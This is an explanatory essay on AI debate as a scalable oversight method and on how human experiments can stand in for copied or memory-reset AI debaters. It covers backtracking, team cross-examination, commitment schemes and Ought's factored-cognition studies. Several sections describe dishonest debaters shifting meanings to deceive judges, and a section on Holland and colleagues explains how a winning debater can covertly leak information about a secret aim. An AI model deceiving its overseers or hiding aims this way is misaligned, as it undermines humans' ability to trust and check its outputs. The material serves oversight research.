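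The number of raters is a harder problem for an experimenter. It depends on K, a measure of how sensitive the final answer is to the individual judgements. If K is 1, shifting the probability of every judgement by up to one percentage point shifts the probability of the final answer by at most about one point. Even then, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. This number does not grow with the length of the debate, as the theorem guarantees, but the honest side's guaranteed chance of winning is still only 60%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result would raise that chance. In a real experiment, the experimenter would use a panel of a few dozen raters and give up the guarantee.

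### When two separated partners are enough

Cryptographers studied how to question separated parties long before anyone proposed AI debate. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) describes a judge questioning two provers who try to convince the judge of a claim. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand, but during the questioning they cannot communicate or hear each other's conversations with the judge. Three years later, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that the problems a judge can solve by questioning two such provers are exactly those in NEXP, the same class that Barnes and colleagues reach with copies.

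The two partners can stand in for a proof too long to write because they have agreed on its contents. Suppose the judge asks the first partner for ten entries and then asks the second for one of those ten, chosen at random. If the first partner changes one entry to make the ten fit together, the second doesn't know about the change, having heard only one question. The judge notices the mismatch one time in ten. Over thirty rounds, a pair that cheats in every round has about a 96% chance of being caught.

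Each prover may remember every question the judge has asked them, and the proof still works as long as the provers cannot talk to each other. If a protocol depends only on this separation, it can be tested with two people in different rooms, without memory resets. They do need a shared strategy that covers whatever the judge may ask. Unbounded provers can agree on an exponentially long table of answers, but two people with an hour to prepare can agree only on the main terms of an argument and perhaps the answers to a few dozen likely questions. If their answers differ on anything else, the cause may be poor preparation rather than dishonesty.

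The theorem covers only problems with a complete mathematical definition, so it may not carry over to human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as what complexity theorists call an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reaches its answers. Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1992) showed that for almost all oracles, single-prover proofs no longer cover all of PSPACE, and they extended their results to the multi-prover systems of Ben-Or and colleagues. A judge who puts random questions to two partners may therefore miss a flaw when the answer depends on what people would say. Debate addresses this by adding an opponent who has a reason to find the flaw. An experimenter can borrow the separate rooms from the multi-prover proofs but should keep the opponent.

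Researchers have not settled whether newer debate protocols will need separated copies. Prover-estimator debate, for example, is a recent design that has no counterarguments, and AISI lists as an open problem whether cross-examination or methods from multi-prover proofs could improve it.

### Sealing the answers in advance

Alice can also commit to her answers before she hears the questions, without showing the answers to anyone. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use this idea to remove the need for a second debater. They object that debate requires two AI models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic.

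In the protocol for human judgement, a single prover runs the whole procedure and lists every question it put to human judgement, with the answer. It then sends the judge only a hash of the list, a short string that changes if anyone alters an entry. Next, it gives a short cryptographic proof that the procedure answers "yes" on the hashed list. Finally, the judge picks some positions in the list at random. The prover reveals those entries, with evidence that they match the hash, and the judge checks each answer against human judgement.

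The number of entries the judge checks depends on how many wrong answers the procedure can tolerate. If up to 5% of the answers can be wrong without changing the result, the judge checks 40 entries, whether the list has a thousand or a million. If more than 5% are wrong, all 40 pass less than 14% of the time. If one wrong answer can change the result, the judge may have to check every entry. Chen and colleagues need the procedure to tolerate some wrong answers because no protocol with a single prover works for every procedure that consults an oracle, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved.

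The security proof uses rewinding, a form of exact replay, but running the protocol does not. To show that a prover that cheats successfully must have had a fixed list, Chen and colleagues imagine an algorithm that returns the prover to the moment after it sent the fingerprint, continues with different challenges, and recovers the list from its replies. The proof covers only provers that can be rewound, which excludes people. With people, however, the experimenter can put the list itself in an envelope and doesn't need to deduce that it exists.

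Keeping Alice's written answers in an envelope commits her to them, as an open record does, but hides them from Bob and the judge until they are needed. This is useful in an experiment where seeing Alice's full argument would give Bob an unintended advantage. Like the open record, it works only if Alice has written the answer down unambiguously.

The fingerprint is secure only if nobody can find two lists that share it. Cryptographers believe this holds for the functions in use but have not proved it. Ben-Or and colleagues avoided such assumptions by keeping two provers apart. Separate rooms and sealed answers both stop someone from adapting an answer to the question, so an experimenter can choose whichever suits the task. Partners can answer questions nobody foresaw, but they may contradict each other because of a misunderstanding, which a sealed list avoids.

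### How little the judge has to read

Spot checks greatly reduce how much the judge must read, even when an opponent is present. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits of the input and transcript that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only with log n, where n is the length of the input in bits.

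The method again uses a written record. If the calculation has s elementary operations, the judge reads log s bits to learn which one Bob disputes, then three more bits that give Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. For a billion operations, the judge reads 33 bits in total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge cannot use many fewer readings. If the judge makes q readings and chooses each one based on the earlier ones, the decision can depend on at most 2<sup>q</sup> − 1 places. An answer that depends on all of a million input bits therefore requires about 20 readings. The paper gives "around 20" as the number of readings for any problem with an input of this size, but that is the minimum, and the formula for s operations gives a higher number for long calculations. Letting the judge choose places at random and accepting an error rate of up to one third saves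 at most three readings.

In an experiment with people, then, the debaters' time is the obstacle even if the judge's is not, because Alice would have to write out a billion results and Bob would have to check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume here that the debaters have no limits, and leave open the case where they do. A human judge also reads sentences rather than bits, and may need a page of context to understand one disputed line.

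### What a winning debater can still give away

None of these devices, including copies, controls what else the judge learns from a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can keep winning with accurate claims while passing on information about something outside the question. In one example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater correctly says that it is, but selects evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause.

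To measure the effect, they analysed the protocol in which Alice states a probability at each step and dice or copies supply the draw. Alice has a secret with two possible values, and she shifts every probability very slightly up for one value and down for the other. When K is 1, shifts smaller than 1 in 2,400 are too small for Bob to challenge successfully, and they hardly affect the result. If the disputed procedure answers "yes" 90% of the time, Alice still wins between about 89% and 91% of the debates. But the information that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift, until the transcript reveals a fixed share of the secret.

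With shifts that small, a substantial leak takes millions of rounds, so no experiment with people will reproduce this channel. The bridge example is a more realistic concern for such experiments, because a debater in an ordinary argument has much more freedom than one choosing between two nearby probabilities. Questioning copies would probably not help, since copies with the same secret aim would all slant their answers the same way and so would not contradict one another.

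Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy: letting Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent statements as well as a single one. With K at 1, a check over the last 256 rounds catches a steady shift of 1 in 2,400. An unbiased Alice still wins at least 60% of the debates in which she is right, while an Alice who shifts her numbers by that much wins less than 1%. The judge has more work to do, because a challenge now means checking a whole stretch of the debate. The check needs a record of earlier rounds but no copies. It catches only steady drift in one direction, the strategy they studied.

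A researcher who scores only the judge's verdicts would miss this kind of leak. Researchers can test for it with people by giving some debaters a secret second aim, then asking the judges about something the debate was not supposed to settle, such as what damaged the bridge. If these judges' answers lean towards the secret aim more than those of judges who watched the other debaters, the transcript has influenced more than the verdict.

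### Matching the substitute to the property

| Property of the copy | What needs it | What people could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of later events | Holding a debater to one reading of a claim after the attack has begun | A complete written argument or a sealed list of answers, if the argument is short enough to write and its terms are clear; otherwise, a person who has seen only the earlier part of the debate |
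| Inability to coordinate | Exposing contradictions in an argument too long to write; drawing fair random numbers | Two partners who agree on a strategy and then answer in separate rooms; public dice where the protocol needs only a random number |
| Identical knowledge | Letting the honest debater find the flaw in answers that nobody has written down | A written record that the opponent can search; otherwise, shared notes and long preparation, which come only partway |
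| Unlimited repetition | Showing a contradiction when a copy gives the revealing answer only some of the time | Random checks of a fixed record, which cannot change its answers; otherwise, several separated people who each answer once |

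## Two ways to imitate a frozen copy with people

On AXRP, Barnes defined the meaning of a statement in a debate as whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it, before learning what came next. A saved copy of an AI debater can supply that answer at any time, but a person usually can't, because they have seen the attack on the statement by the time anyone asks. In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes for a saved copy. Under backtracking, the author answers anyway, and the debate returns to the earlier round if the answer is a surprise. With teams of two, a partner who has not seen the attack answers the same question.

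### Backtracking

Take the iceberg debate again, with Alice as the dishonest debater and Bob as the honest one. With backtracking, it might go like this:

1. Alice writes that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over.
2. Bob assumes she means the displacement of the ice alone, which does increase. He therefore attacks the step from there to the spilling.
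3. Two rounds later, Bob asks Alice what she meant. To defend the step, she says she meant the ice and the air together.
4. Bob expected a different answer, so the debate returns to the round in which Alice made the claim.
5. Alice confirms her answer and has to keep to it from then on.
6. Bob chooses his attack again. This time he disputes that the displacement increases, which is false of the ice and the air together.

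In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano kept this procedure with small changes. The debaters should first tell each other as much as possible about how they would answer questions. A questioner who is surprised by an answer can then go back to the point where the disputed term first appeared and change earlier answers or the choice of where the debate went.

A debate that ends without backtracking is equivalent to one in which both debaters committed to their answers at the start. Ambiguity helps Alice only if Bob has to choose his attack without knowing which reading she will defend. If none of her answers surprised him, he already knew the readings when he chose, so a written list of her answers would not have changed where he attacked.

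This reasoning assumes that Bob expected a single answer. He might instead foresee that Alice will say "the ice alone" if he attacks one step and "the ice and the air" if he attacks the other. Neither answer would surprise him, so the debate would never go back, and Alice would keep both readings. An experimenter can prevent this by having Bob write down the one answer he expects before he chooses where to attack, and counting any other answer as a surprise. The written prediction also makes it harder for Bob to falsely claim surprise later, though he can only make predictions about terms he already suspects.

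### What backtracking costs

A debater who is about to lose can prevent the debate from ending by repeatedly claiming to be surprised. Barnes and colleagues therefore relied on the players' good faith. They thought this was acceptable because the players only had to be fair when carrying out the substitute, and Alice could still argue for the wrong answer as cunningly as she liked.

Colleagues can probably keep those two things apart, but that is harder for an outsider whose job is to break the rules. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people to play the dishonest debater. She wanted testers who were very good at deception and believed some dishonest strategy should win, but who would cooperate in working out the rules of the experiment. Such a tester would see backtracking as an obvious way to stall.

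The debaters also need to explain their meanings to each other in good faith, because the procedure works only if they are seldom surprised. One reader of Barnes and colleagues doubted that even two copies of an AI model would know each other's plans, since each could put all its effort into its own side of the question. The reply was that the two debaters could share their internal computations as well as their training, but people can only talk. If Alice and Bob talk for an hour beforehand, they may clear up much of the ambiguity that cross-examination is meant to resolve. The comparison debates should therefore include the same hour of talk, or experimenters will mistake the benefit of the conversation for a benefit of cross-examination.

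People also cannot forget the abandoned line of argument, as Irving and Askell found when they let debaters take back moves. Alice has to keep to her reading of "displacement", but she now knows how Bob attacks and can prepare a better defence elsewhere. Bob has heard her defence and gets a second attempt after his first has failed. A frozen copy would give neither of them this advantage, and it is hard to say which side gains more. An experimenter could measure how much a second attempt helps by letting honest debaters in some of the comparison debates go back once and choose a new attack, without holding anyone to fixed answers.

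Replays can also multiply, and Barnes and colleagues warned that the game could take exponentially long. Suppose a debate has ten rounds and the players can play each round twice every time they reach it. They could then play the first round twice, the second four times and the last 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times. That makes 2,046 rounds in all, or 341 hours at ten minutes a round.

With a limit of three returns, they would play at most 40 rounds, which takes under seven hours. But Alice could use up the limit by giving surprising answers about trivial terms and then reinterpret the term that matters. Deducting a little from her score for each surprising answer would discourage this, but it would also penalise honest debaters for misunderstandings.

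### Teams of two

Teams of two depend less on good faith. Alice now has a partner, Anna, and Bob has a partner, Ben. The February 2020 procedure has five steps:

1. Anna and Ben leave the room. Alice and Bob debate, adding as many notes as they like about what they mean. Both debaters can read the notes, but the judge cannot.
2. Bob asks about something Alice wrote in round two. He suspects that her answer depends on what has happened since, so he challenges it.
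3. Anna reads the debate and the notes up to the statement in question, then answers the same question.
4. Ben reads the whole debate so far, the question and both answers, without knowing who gave which.
5. Ben guesses which answer is Anna's. If he is right, Bob's team wins the debate.

Ben can see where Bob attacked, so he knows which meaning would help Alice now. If she has switched to "the ice and the air" to escape an attack, Anna, who doesn't know about the attack, will often say "the ice alone". Ben should guess that the answer less convenient for Alice is Anna's. If Alice has kept to one meaning and explained it in her notes, the two answers should be similar, and Ben can only guess at random.

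A simple check for whether the answers match could fail over wording. As a reader of Barnes and colleagues pointed out, one partner may say "dog" and the other "canine". Ben's guess is meant to depend only on differences that matter, but he might also recognise Anna's style, or notice that one answer contains a word that nobody used until round four. An honest Alice could then lose the debate. To prevent this, someone who has not followed the debate could rewrite both answers in the same plain form.

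Barnes and Christiano described a simpler version in December 2020, in which nobody guesses or wins outright. When Bob asks his question, Anna reads the debate up to the original statement and answers in Alice's place.

| | February 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers Bob's question | Alice, and then Anna if Bob challenges | Anna |
| Who decides whether the team has contradicted itself | Ben, through his guess | The judge, after Bob quotes Anna's answer |
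| What Alice stands to lose | The whole debate | Whatever the contradiction costs her with the judge |
| Alice's reason to write clear notes | They make Anna's answer harder to tell from hers | She has to live with Anna's answer |

The December version is closer to the original rule, in which the copy's answer goes into the transcript and Bob can hear it before choosing his attack. But any misunderstanding between Alice and Anna counts against Alice, even if she is honest.

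Barnes and colleagues wrote of the February version, "We haven't tested this method", and expected to find problems with it. That summer, Barnes offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months. This was an opportunity to test the method, but the advertisement does not mention teams. In December, Barnes and Christiano listed backtracking and team debate as solutions to the problem of cross-examining humans, but did not report how many debates had used either one or how well the judges did. Nobody seems to have published a test of either method since.

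### Why a blind challenge pays

The February rules do not specify what happens if Ben guesses wrong, and readers soon asked about this. One noticed that even if Alice and Anna give equivalent answers, Ben can toss a coin and be right half the time. Suppose Bob is the dishonest debater this time and has a 30% chance of winning if the debate goes on. If a wrong guess loses him the debate, a challenge still raises his chance to 50%. If a wrong guess carries no penalty, he wins half the time through the challenge and 30% of the other half by arguing, for a total of 65%. Three challenges without a penalty would raise his chance to 91%. A second reader called this a fatal flaw and said that a baseless challenge should have only a tiny chance of success.

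When a wrong guess loses the debate, Bob gains from a challenge only if Ben is more likely to guess right than Bob is to win by argument. An honest Bob who is 85% likely to win should therefore not challenge, even if Alice is plainly changing her meaning and Ben would be right 80% of the time. The debaters who challenge will mostly be those who are losing, so an experimenter cannot conclude from a large number of challenges that the opponents were changing their meaning.

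The rule could instead require Ben to guess correctly on several different questions. Requiring five correct guesses out of five would cut a blind guesser's chance of success to 3%, but it would also cut the chance for a guesser who is right 80% of the time to 33%. An honest Bob with a 50% chance of winning by argument would then never use the rule, however slippery Alice was. The table gives the chance of a successful challenge under several requirements, assuming the guesses are independent.

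| Correct guesses required | Blind guesser | Guesser right 60% of the time | Guesser right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 8% | 33% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 34% | 74% |
| 15 of 20 | 2% | 13% | 80% |

Requiring 15 correct guesses out of 20 stops blind challenges without weakening a good guesser. But Alice and Anna would both have to answer twenty questions about a single round. Few 250-character statements also contain twenty separate ambiguities.

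A challenge also requires Ben to read the whole debate before he guesses, so he can no longer stand in for an earlier Bob if Alice later wants to challenge one of Bob's answers. The reader who noticed the coin toss also saw that Bob might challenge for this reason. If Bob has given two conflicting answers, a challenge lets Ben see which one Bob now needs. And if the rules allow only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it early to keep the honest team from using it. A third member on each team would solve the first problem, since one partner could guess while the other stayed outside. Giving each team its own challenge would solve the second.

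Another reader worried that Anna might predict the rest of the debate. If an argument has one obvious weak point, Anna can guess that Bob attacked it and give the answer that would help Alice most. Ben then sees two matching answers, although neither reflects what Alice originally meant. If Anna predicts the attack correctly 70% of the time, Alice's change of meaning goes unnoticed in about 70% of challenges.

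A frozen copy could make the same prediction but would gain less from it, because Bob can question the copy first and attack afterwards. The reader similarly advised Bob to ask as soon as he suspects an ambiguity, even if he then has to drop his current line of argument and start another. The December version makes this easy because Bob can question Anna before he attacks anything. If her answer is tailored to an attack he has not made yet, he can choose a different attack.

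### Yes-or-no questions and reversed questions

The reader of Barnes and colleagues who called blind challenges a fatal flaw proposed a version without Ben's guess. Bob picks an earlier round and asks a yes-or-no question about it. Alice answers, Anna answers from the notes up to that round, and Bob wins outright if their answers differ. Bob gains nothing if they agree, so he can no longer win by tossing a coin. Ben stays outside, so Alice can still challenge Bob later.

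The reader thought the protocol was still weak because Bob could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that even honest partners would often disagree, such as a more sophisticated version of whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. His success depends on the honest inconsistency rate, which is how often two stand-ins for the same honest debater give answers that count as different. If the rate is 5% and Bob may ask ten unrelated questions, the chance of at least one disagreement is about 40%. Because Bob chooses the questions, the relevant rate is the one for questions designed to divide an honest team, which will be higher than the rate for ordinary questions.

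Alice and Anna can also protect themselves by agreeing to answer "yes" to every question. This carries some risk because their answers also count in the argument. Bob can ask whether "displacement" means the ice alone, get a "yes" and attack the argument on that reading. Still, their answers never contradict each other, even though Alice may not have had any particular meaning in mind.

Another reader suggested catching such a pair by reversing the question at random, so that one partner hears "Is the animal a dog?" and the other hears "Is the animal not a dog?". If one partner always gets the reversed question, two people who always say "yes" will contradict each other every time. If a separate coin toss decides for each partner, they will contradict each other half the time. But the word "not" reveals the reversal, so Alice and Anna could agree to say "no" whenever they hear it and "yes"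 otherwise, and they would look consistent.

Two questions that both sound natural work better. One partner could hear "Does the displacement include that of the air?" and the other "Does the displacement cover only the ice?". Neither is obviously the reversed version, so the partners have no signal to coordinate on. Bob could then ask only questions that can be reversed this way, which excludes the many questions about an unfamiliar physical concept that have more than two possible answers.

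A guessing game from the same discussion shows a further limit of yes-or-no questions. One player thinks of a word, and the other asks questions to narrow it down. The first player can cheat by repeatedly switching to a new word that fits all the answers so far. If Alice and Anna must both name the word, Alice needs to have chosen one and written it in her notes. If they only have to say whether the notes contain a word, both can say "yes" when there is none, because Alice may have used the notes to tell Anna to pretend.

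An open question is therefore a better test of whether Alice had a definite meaning, but a yes-or-no question is easier to score. An experimenter can get most of both advantages by asking an open question and having someone who knows nothing about the debate match each answer to a short list of possible readings.

### Pairs questioned separately about a lunch

All these rules work only if honest partners agree much more often than dishonest ones. Nobody has measured this for debaters, but psychologists have measured something similar for suspects. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) interviewed the members of each pair separately about having had lunch together, which only some of the pairs had done. In *Getting into the Minds of Pairs of Liars and Truth Tellers*, Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2010) describe the procedure used with 20 truthful and 20 lying pairs of undergraduates.

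An experimenter took each truthful pair to a restaurant and came back for them 45 minutes later. Each lying pair took two £5 notes from a purse in an empty room and was given the alibi that they had been at lunch. All pairs learned that they were suspected of taking the money, and had ten minutes together before the interviews. Each person would earn £10 if the interviewer believed them. Some pairs were interviewed a week later rather than on the same day.

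The interviewer began with general questions that a liar would expect. The interviewer then asked where things were in the restaurant and in what order events happened, and requested a drawing of the layout. Vrij and colleagues found that lying pairs agreed with each other less than truthful pairs did, but only on the unexpected questions. According to *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016), agreement on those questions was enough to classify between 60% and 80% of truth-tellers and liars correctly. The drawings distinguished the two groups particularly well.

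How the pairs used their ten minutes helps to explain the result. Vrij and colleagues report that 26 of the 40 liars had prepared a strategy with their partner, compared with 12 of the 40 truth-tellers. Most of the truth-tellers who had not prepared thought it unnecessary. Of those 26 liars, eight had discussed the food and drink, but only three had discussed where they sat. Four had agreed to be vague so that they would not contradict each other, which is the evasion that Barnes and her co-workers feared from a dishonest debater. Afterwards, the liars worried most about their answers on the layout.

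For an experimenter who wants to use teams of two, the errors matter more than the successes. If 60% to 80% of truth-tellers were classified correctly, then 20% to 40% were misclassified as liars, although they had sat at the same table and had every reason to agree. This is not exactly an honest inconsistency rate, because the researchers measured how closely two accounts matched, and a truthful pair could be misclassified without contradicting each other. But it suggests that honest disagreement is common enough to make a debate unreliable if a single mismatch decides it.

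Other studies suggest that consistency is an even weaker sign of honesty. Vernham and colleagues found 20 studies of lying in groups and concluded that truthful groups are often no more consistent than lying ones, and sometimes less. Their explanation is that liars repeat the story they prepared, while truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory, and two people's memories gain and lose different details. Adults who judged pairs by the consistency of their statements were right between 52.5% and 70% of the time.

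Unexpected questions may not help the person who has to decide, either. In two experiments, *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) found that such questions did not raise interviewers' accuracy above chance. Ben's task is easier in one respect, because he has read the debate and knows which answer would suit Alice. Even so, 80% accuracy looks optimistic. If he is right 60% of the time, he has only an 8% chance of getting all five guesses right and passing the test.

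An experimenter also has to decide what counts as a different answer. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled the same event twice, with different prompts. The two accounts seldom contradicted each other. Most of the differences were details that appeared in only one account. Of the added details, 87% were accurate, as were 93% of the omitted ones, compared with 49% of the contradictory ones. If the same holds for debaters, an experimenter should ignore anything that one partner leaves out and count only answers that cannot both be true.

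Questions about central points should also produce fewer false alarms. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* found that innocent suspects, interviewed twice, were somewhat more consistent about central details than peripheral ones. A debate rule could require Bob to ask only about a term used in the disputed step. This would also rule out most of the obscure questions that could trap an honest team.

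The comparison with suspects is imperfect. Two people who had lunch together share a memory, but Anna has to work out what Alice meant by a sentence Alice wrote while Anna was out of the room. Two honest physicists will probably agree that melting ice does not raise the water level, but they may well disagree about whether a particular phrase covered the air bubble, which is what Bob's question is about. However, Anna can read Alice's notes, while the students had to rely on memory.

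### Measuring the honest inconsistency rate

An experimenter can measure the rate in a pilot study before running full team debates. Each team needs three members instead of two: Alice, who debates, and two partners who read only as far as the disputed statement. Opponents write questions meant to divide the team, and all three members answer separately. Raters who don't know which side the team is on count two answers as different only if the difference would change which step of the argument is false.

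The two partners have read the same material, so any disagreement between them comes from ambiguous wording or from differences between them as people. Alice and a partner may also disagree because Alice knows what she had in mind when she wrote the statement and has seen what came after it. Running the same test with honest and dishonest teams shows how much of the difference comes from dishonesty.

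In an invented example, Alice disagrees with a partner on 12% of questions when she is honest and 45% when she is dishonest. If she was equally likely to be honest or dishonest, the probability that she is dishonest after a contradiction is 45/(45 + 12), or 79%. With rates of 30% and 35%, the probability is only 54%, and a judge who treats the contradiction as proof of lying will be wrong almost half the time. Any estimate of judges' accuracy with this proxy therefore has to include how often honest participants disagree with their partners.

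The pilot needs a fair number of questions. If honest partners disagree on 10 out of 100, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The rate will also depend on how well the partners know each other and how long they have had to prepare, since separated partners can reliably agree only on what they have settled beforehand, as in the multi-prover proofs. A rate measured with partners who had worked together for a month would be too low for two students who met that morning. The pilot and the main experiment should therefore use the same preparation time and the same limit on notes.

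## Using fresh participants in place of memory resets

A team debate needs one partner who has missed part of the debate. Other protocols need dozens of workers who each see a small piece of a task and know nothing about the rest. Operators can reset one AI model before each piece, but an experimenter working with people has to give each piece to someone new, or allow so little time for it that nobody can work out what the whole task is.

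### Why the worker has to forget

In factored cognition, the workers who receive parts of a hard problem don't know the larger problem. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, call a part "self-contained" if someone can solve it without knowing the larger problem. A person working on part of a physics problem would not need to have seen the whole problem, or even to know that it was about physics.

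Iterated amplification, a training method that Paul Christiano proposed, depends on this kind of splitting. Barnes explained it on AXRP with the example of choosing where to go on holiday. If you could pass smaller questions to copies of yourself, one copy could look up flight prices, another could compare climates, and a third could check travel restrictions. Each copy could pass still smaller questions to more copies.

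In training, a model first learns to imitate a person doing these small tasks. The person then answers larger questions by handing parts of them to the model, and a second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. After many rounds of this, the latest model should answer as a whole tree of people would.

A model that imitates a worker receives only the worker's small question. If the worker answered partly from memory of the other parts, the model would lack information it needed to give the same answer. Memory would also spoil an experiment, because someone who has seen every part has seen the whole task and may solve it by ordinary thinking.

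This means amplification takes many people to test. Barnes told Filan that a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge because it follows a single path through the tree. If every question splits into three, a tree with three levels needs 13 people and a tree with five levels needs 121, since nobody can work on the same tree twice.

### Reading questions in 90 seconds

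Ought, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, ran most of the known experiments of this kind. As of July 2018, it had tried factored cognition only informally, with one person doing all the parts (Ought, 2018). It planned to have about five people share the work to learn how much harder the task becomes when the workers really are isolated.

By its December 2018 update, Ought had held seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten people each, or about 50 hours of participants' time. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, confirmed that people in its early experiments knew the research background.

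In all but one session, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each participant saw one small workspace at a time and, in all but the last session, usually had 90 seconds to answer its question or split it into smaller ones. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the group finished only a few. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

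The difference in time could come from splitting the question, which takes work even for someone who remembers everything, and from the added work of operating in isolation and explaining things to strangers. A reset model would avoid only the explaining, and Ought's figures do not show how much time each of the three adds.

To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", participants with full information who directly answer the parts that seem certain to be solvable by further splitting. The isolated workers handle the doubtful parts. This shortcut is sensible, but it makes the protocol look better than it is whenever the experimenter wrongly judges a part to be easy.

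### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought also ran a relay in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. Each player had ten minutes to work on a problem, using a shared document of notes and the code so far. The next player had seen none of this work before their turn.

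The players spent about 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. That is an average of only about 72 minutes per problem, while Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Just 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Many of the failures may therefore be chains that stopped too early.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent a total of almost seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end. Goldhaber and Evans thought the program had become too large and complex for anyone to find the error in ten minutes.

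One player described opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the entire turn reading. This player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The player could do that job without understanding the full problem, so it was self-contained in the sense that factored cognition requires. Most turns were not self-contained in this way. The relay mainly tested whether notes can replace memory, since every player could read the original problem.

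Ought also acknowledged that some players could not have solved these problems even alone, so it was hard to tell whether the handovers had caused a failure. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than ordinary work. Goldhaber later added that the choice of problems, the teams or the software might explain the poor results.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

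In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers in parts to having them check experts' answers in parts, which it called factored evaluation. Producing answers had required enormous trees of sub-questions, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the first version. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed answers, one honest and one meant to deceive. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question then went to a different judge, who chose between the experts' answers to it in the same way.

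These trees also grew, and one ran for more than two months without reaching an answer. It had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, or almost nine each. Some assignments may have gone to the experts, who were supposed to know the review, but 22 people were too few to provide a fresh participant each time. Ought then had the experts agree to explore a single path and yield to each other on everything else, which made the game close to debate. Ought had not yet shown that the method reliably picked the honest answer.

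*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a smaller experiment with clearer numbers, which used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was right or at least 90% sure was wrong, and built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step.

Each judge saw one step of an argument, at most about 600 characters. Some judges estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true given its quotations, and others estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged every step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

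Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method rejected 24 of the false claims but also 14 of the true ones, so it was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the data, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%.

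Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but is brittle, because judges disagreed widely about the same step. An argument passes only if every step does, so this disagreement can cause sound arguments to fail. If judges approve a sound step 90% of the time, a sound argument passes 59% of the time with five steps and 4% of the time with 30.

At least one error came from the protocol itself rather than from using people. The false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The review made clear elsewhere that they were older, but no short quotation showed it. A reset model that saw only this step could make the same mistake.

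Ought also could not keep its judges fully isolated. Each full argument received about 32 judgments, so giving each judge only one step would have taken about 32 people per argument. Many participants judged several steps of the same argument. Ought avoided this where it could, asked judges whether they had learned anything relevant from other steps, and discarded their judgments if they said they had. This check can miss influence that a judge did not notice.

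Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments in late 2019 and turned to building a forecasting tool. Wei Dai, commenting on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), said the results did not seem very conclusive. That criticism is fair because the best result depended on passing marks that nobody had tested on new arguments.

### A person who only defines the question

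In the OpenAI debates, an isolated person called the question-definer had a much narrower job. They only ruled on what a physics problem meant, so that the debaters would not argue about it. Barnes and Christiano doubted that longer problem statements would remove the need for this role, because a long explanation can leave gaps too.

The question-definer sees only the debaters' questions about the problem's wording, but may read other problems from the same set to learn which simplifications their author usually makes. Barnes and Christiano wanted the definer to know about as much physics as the judge. A definer who could solve the problem might favour the reading that fitted the solution.

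Isolation works here because the definer's ruling fixes what the question means from then on, so it does little harm that another person might have ruled differently. A partner in a team debate, by contrast, has to reproduce the debater's thinking and can be wrong about what the debater meant. The definer also does not need to forget anything, since remembering earlier rulings helps keep later ones consistent.

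A debater can still reveal the dispute through the wording of a question, so a neutral person should rephrase any question that does more than ask about the problem. A ruling can also change which answer is correct, for example by adding friction to a problem whose published solution ignores it. The experimenter should check the rulings against the solution before scoring the debate.

### How a new person differs from a reset mind

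Like a reset model, a new participant has no memory of the question. But a reset model keeps its vocabulary and skills, while a new person may use words differently from the last worker or be worse at the task. These differences make a protocol look weaker than it would with an AI, because some failures come from variation between participants.

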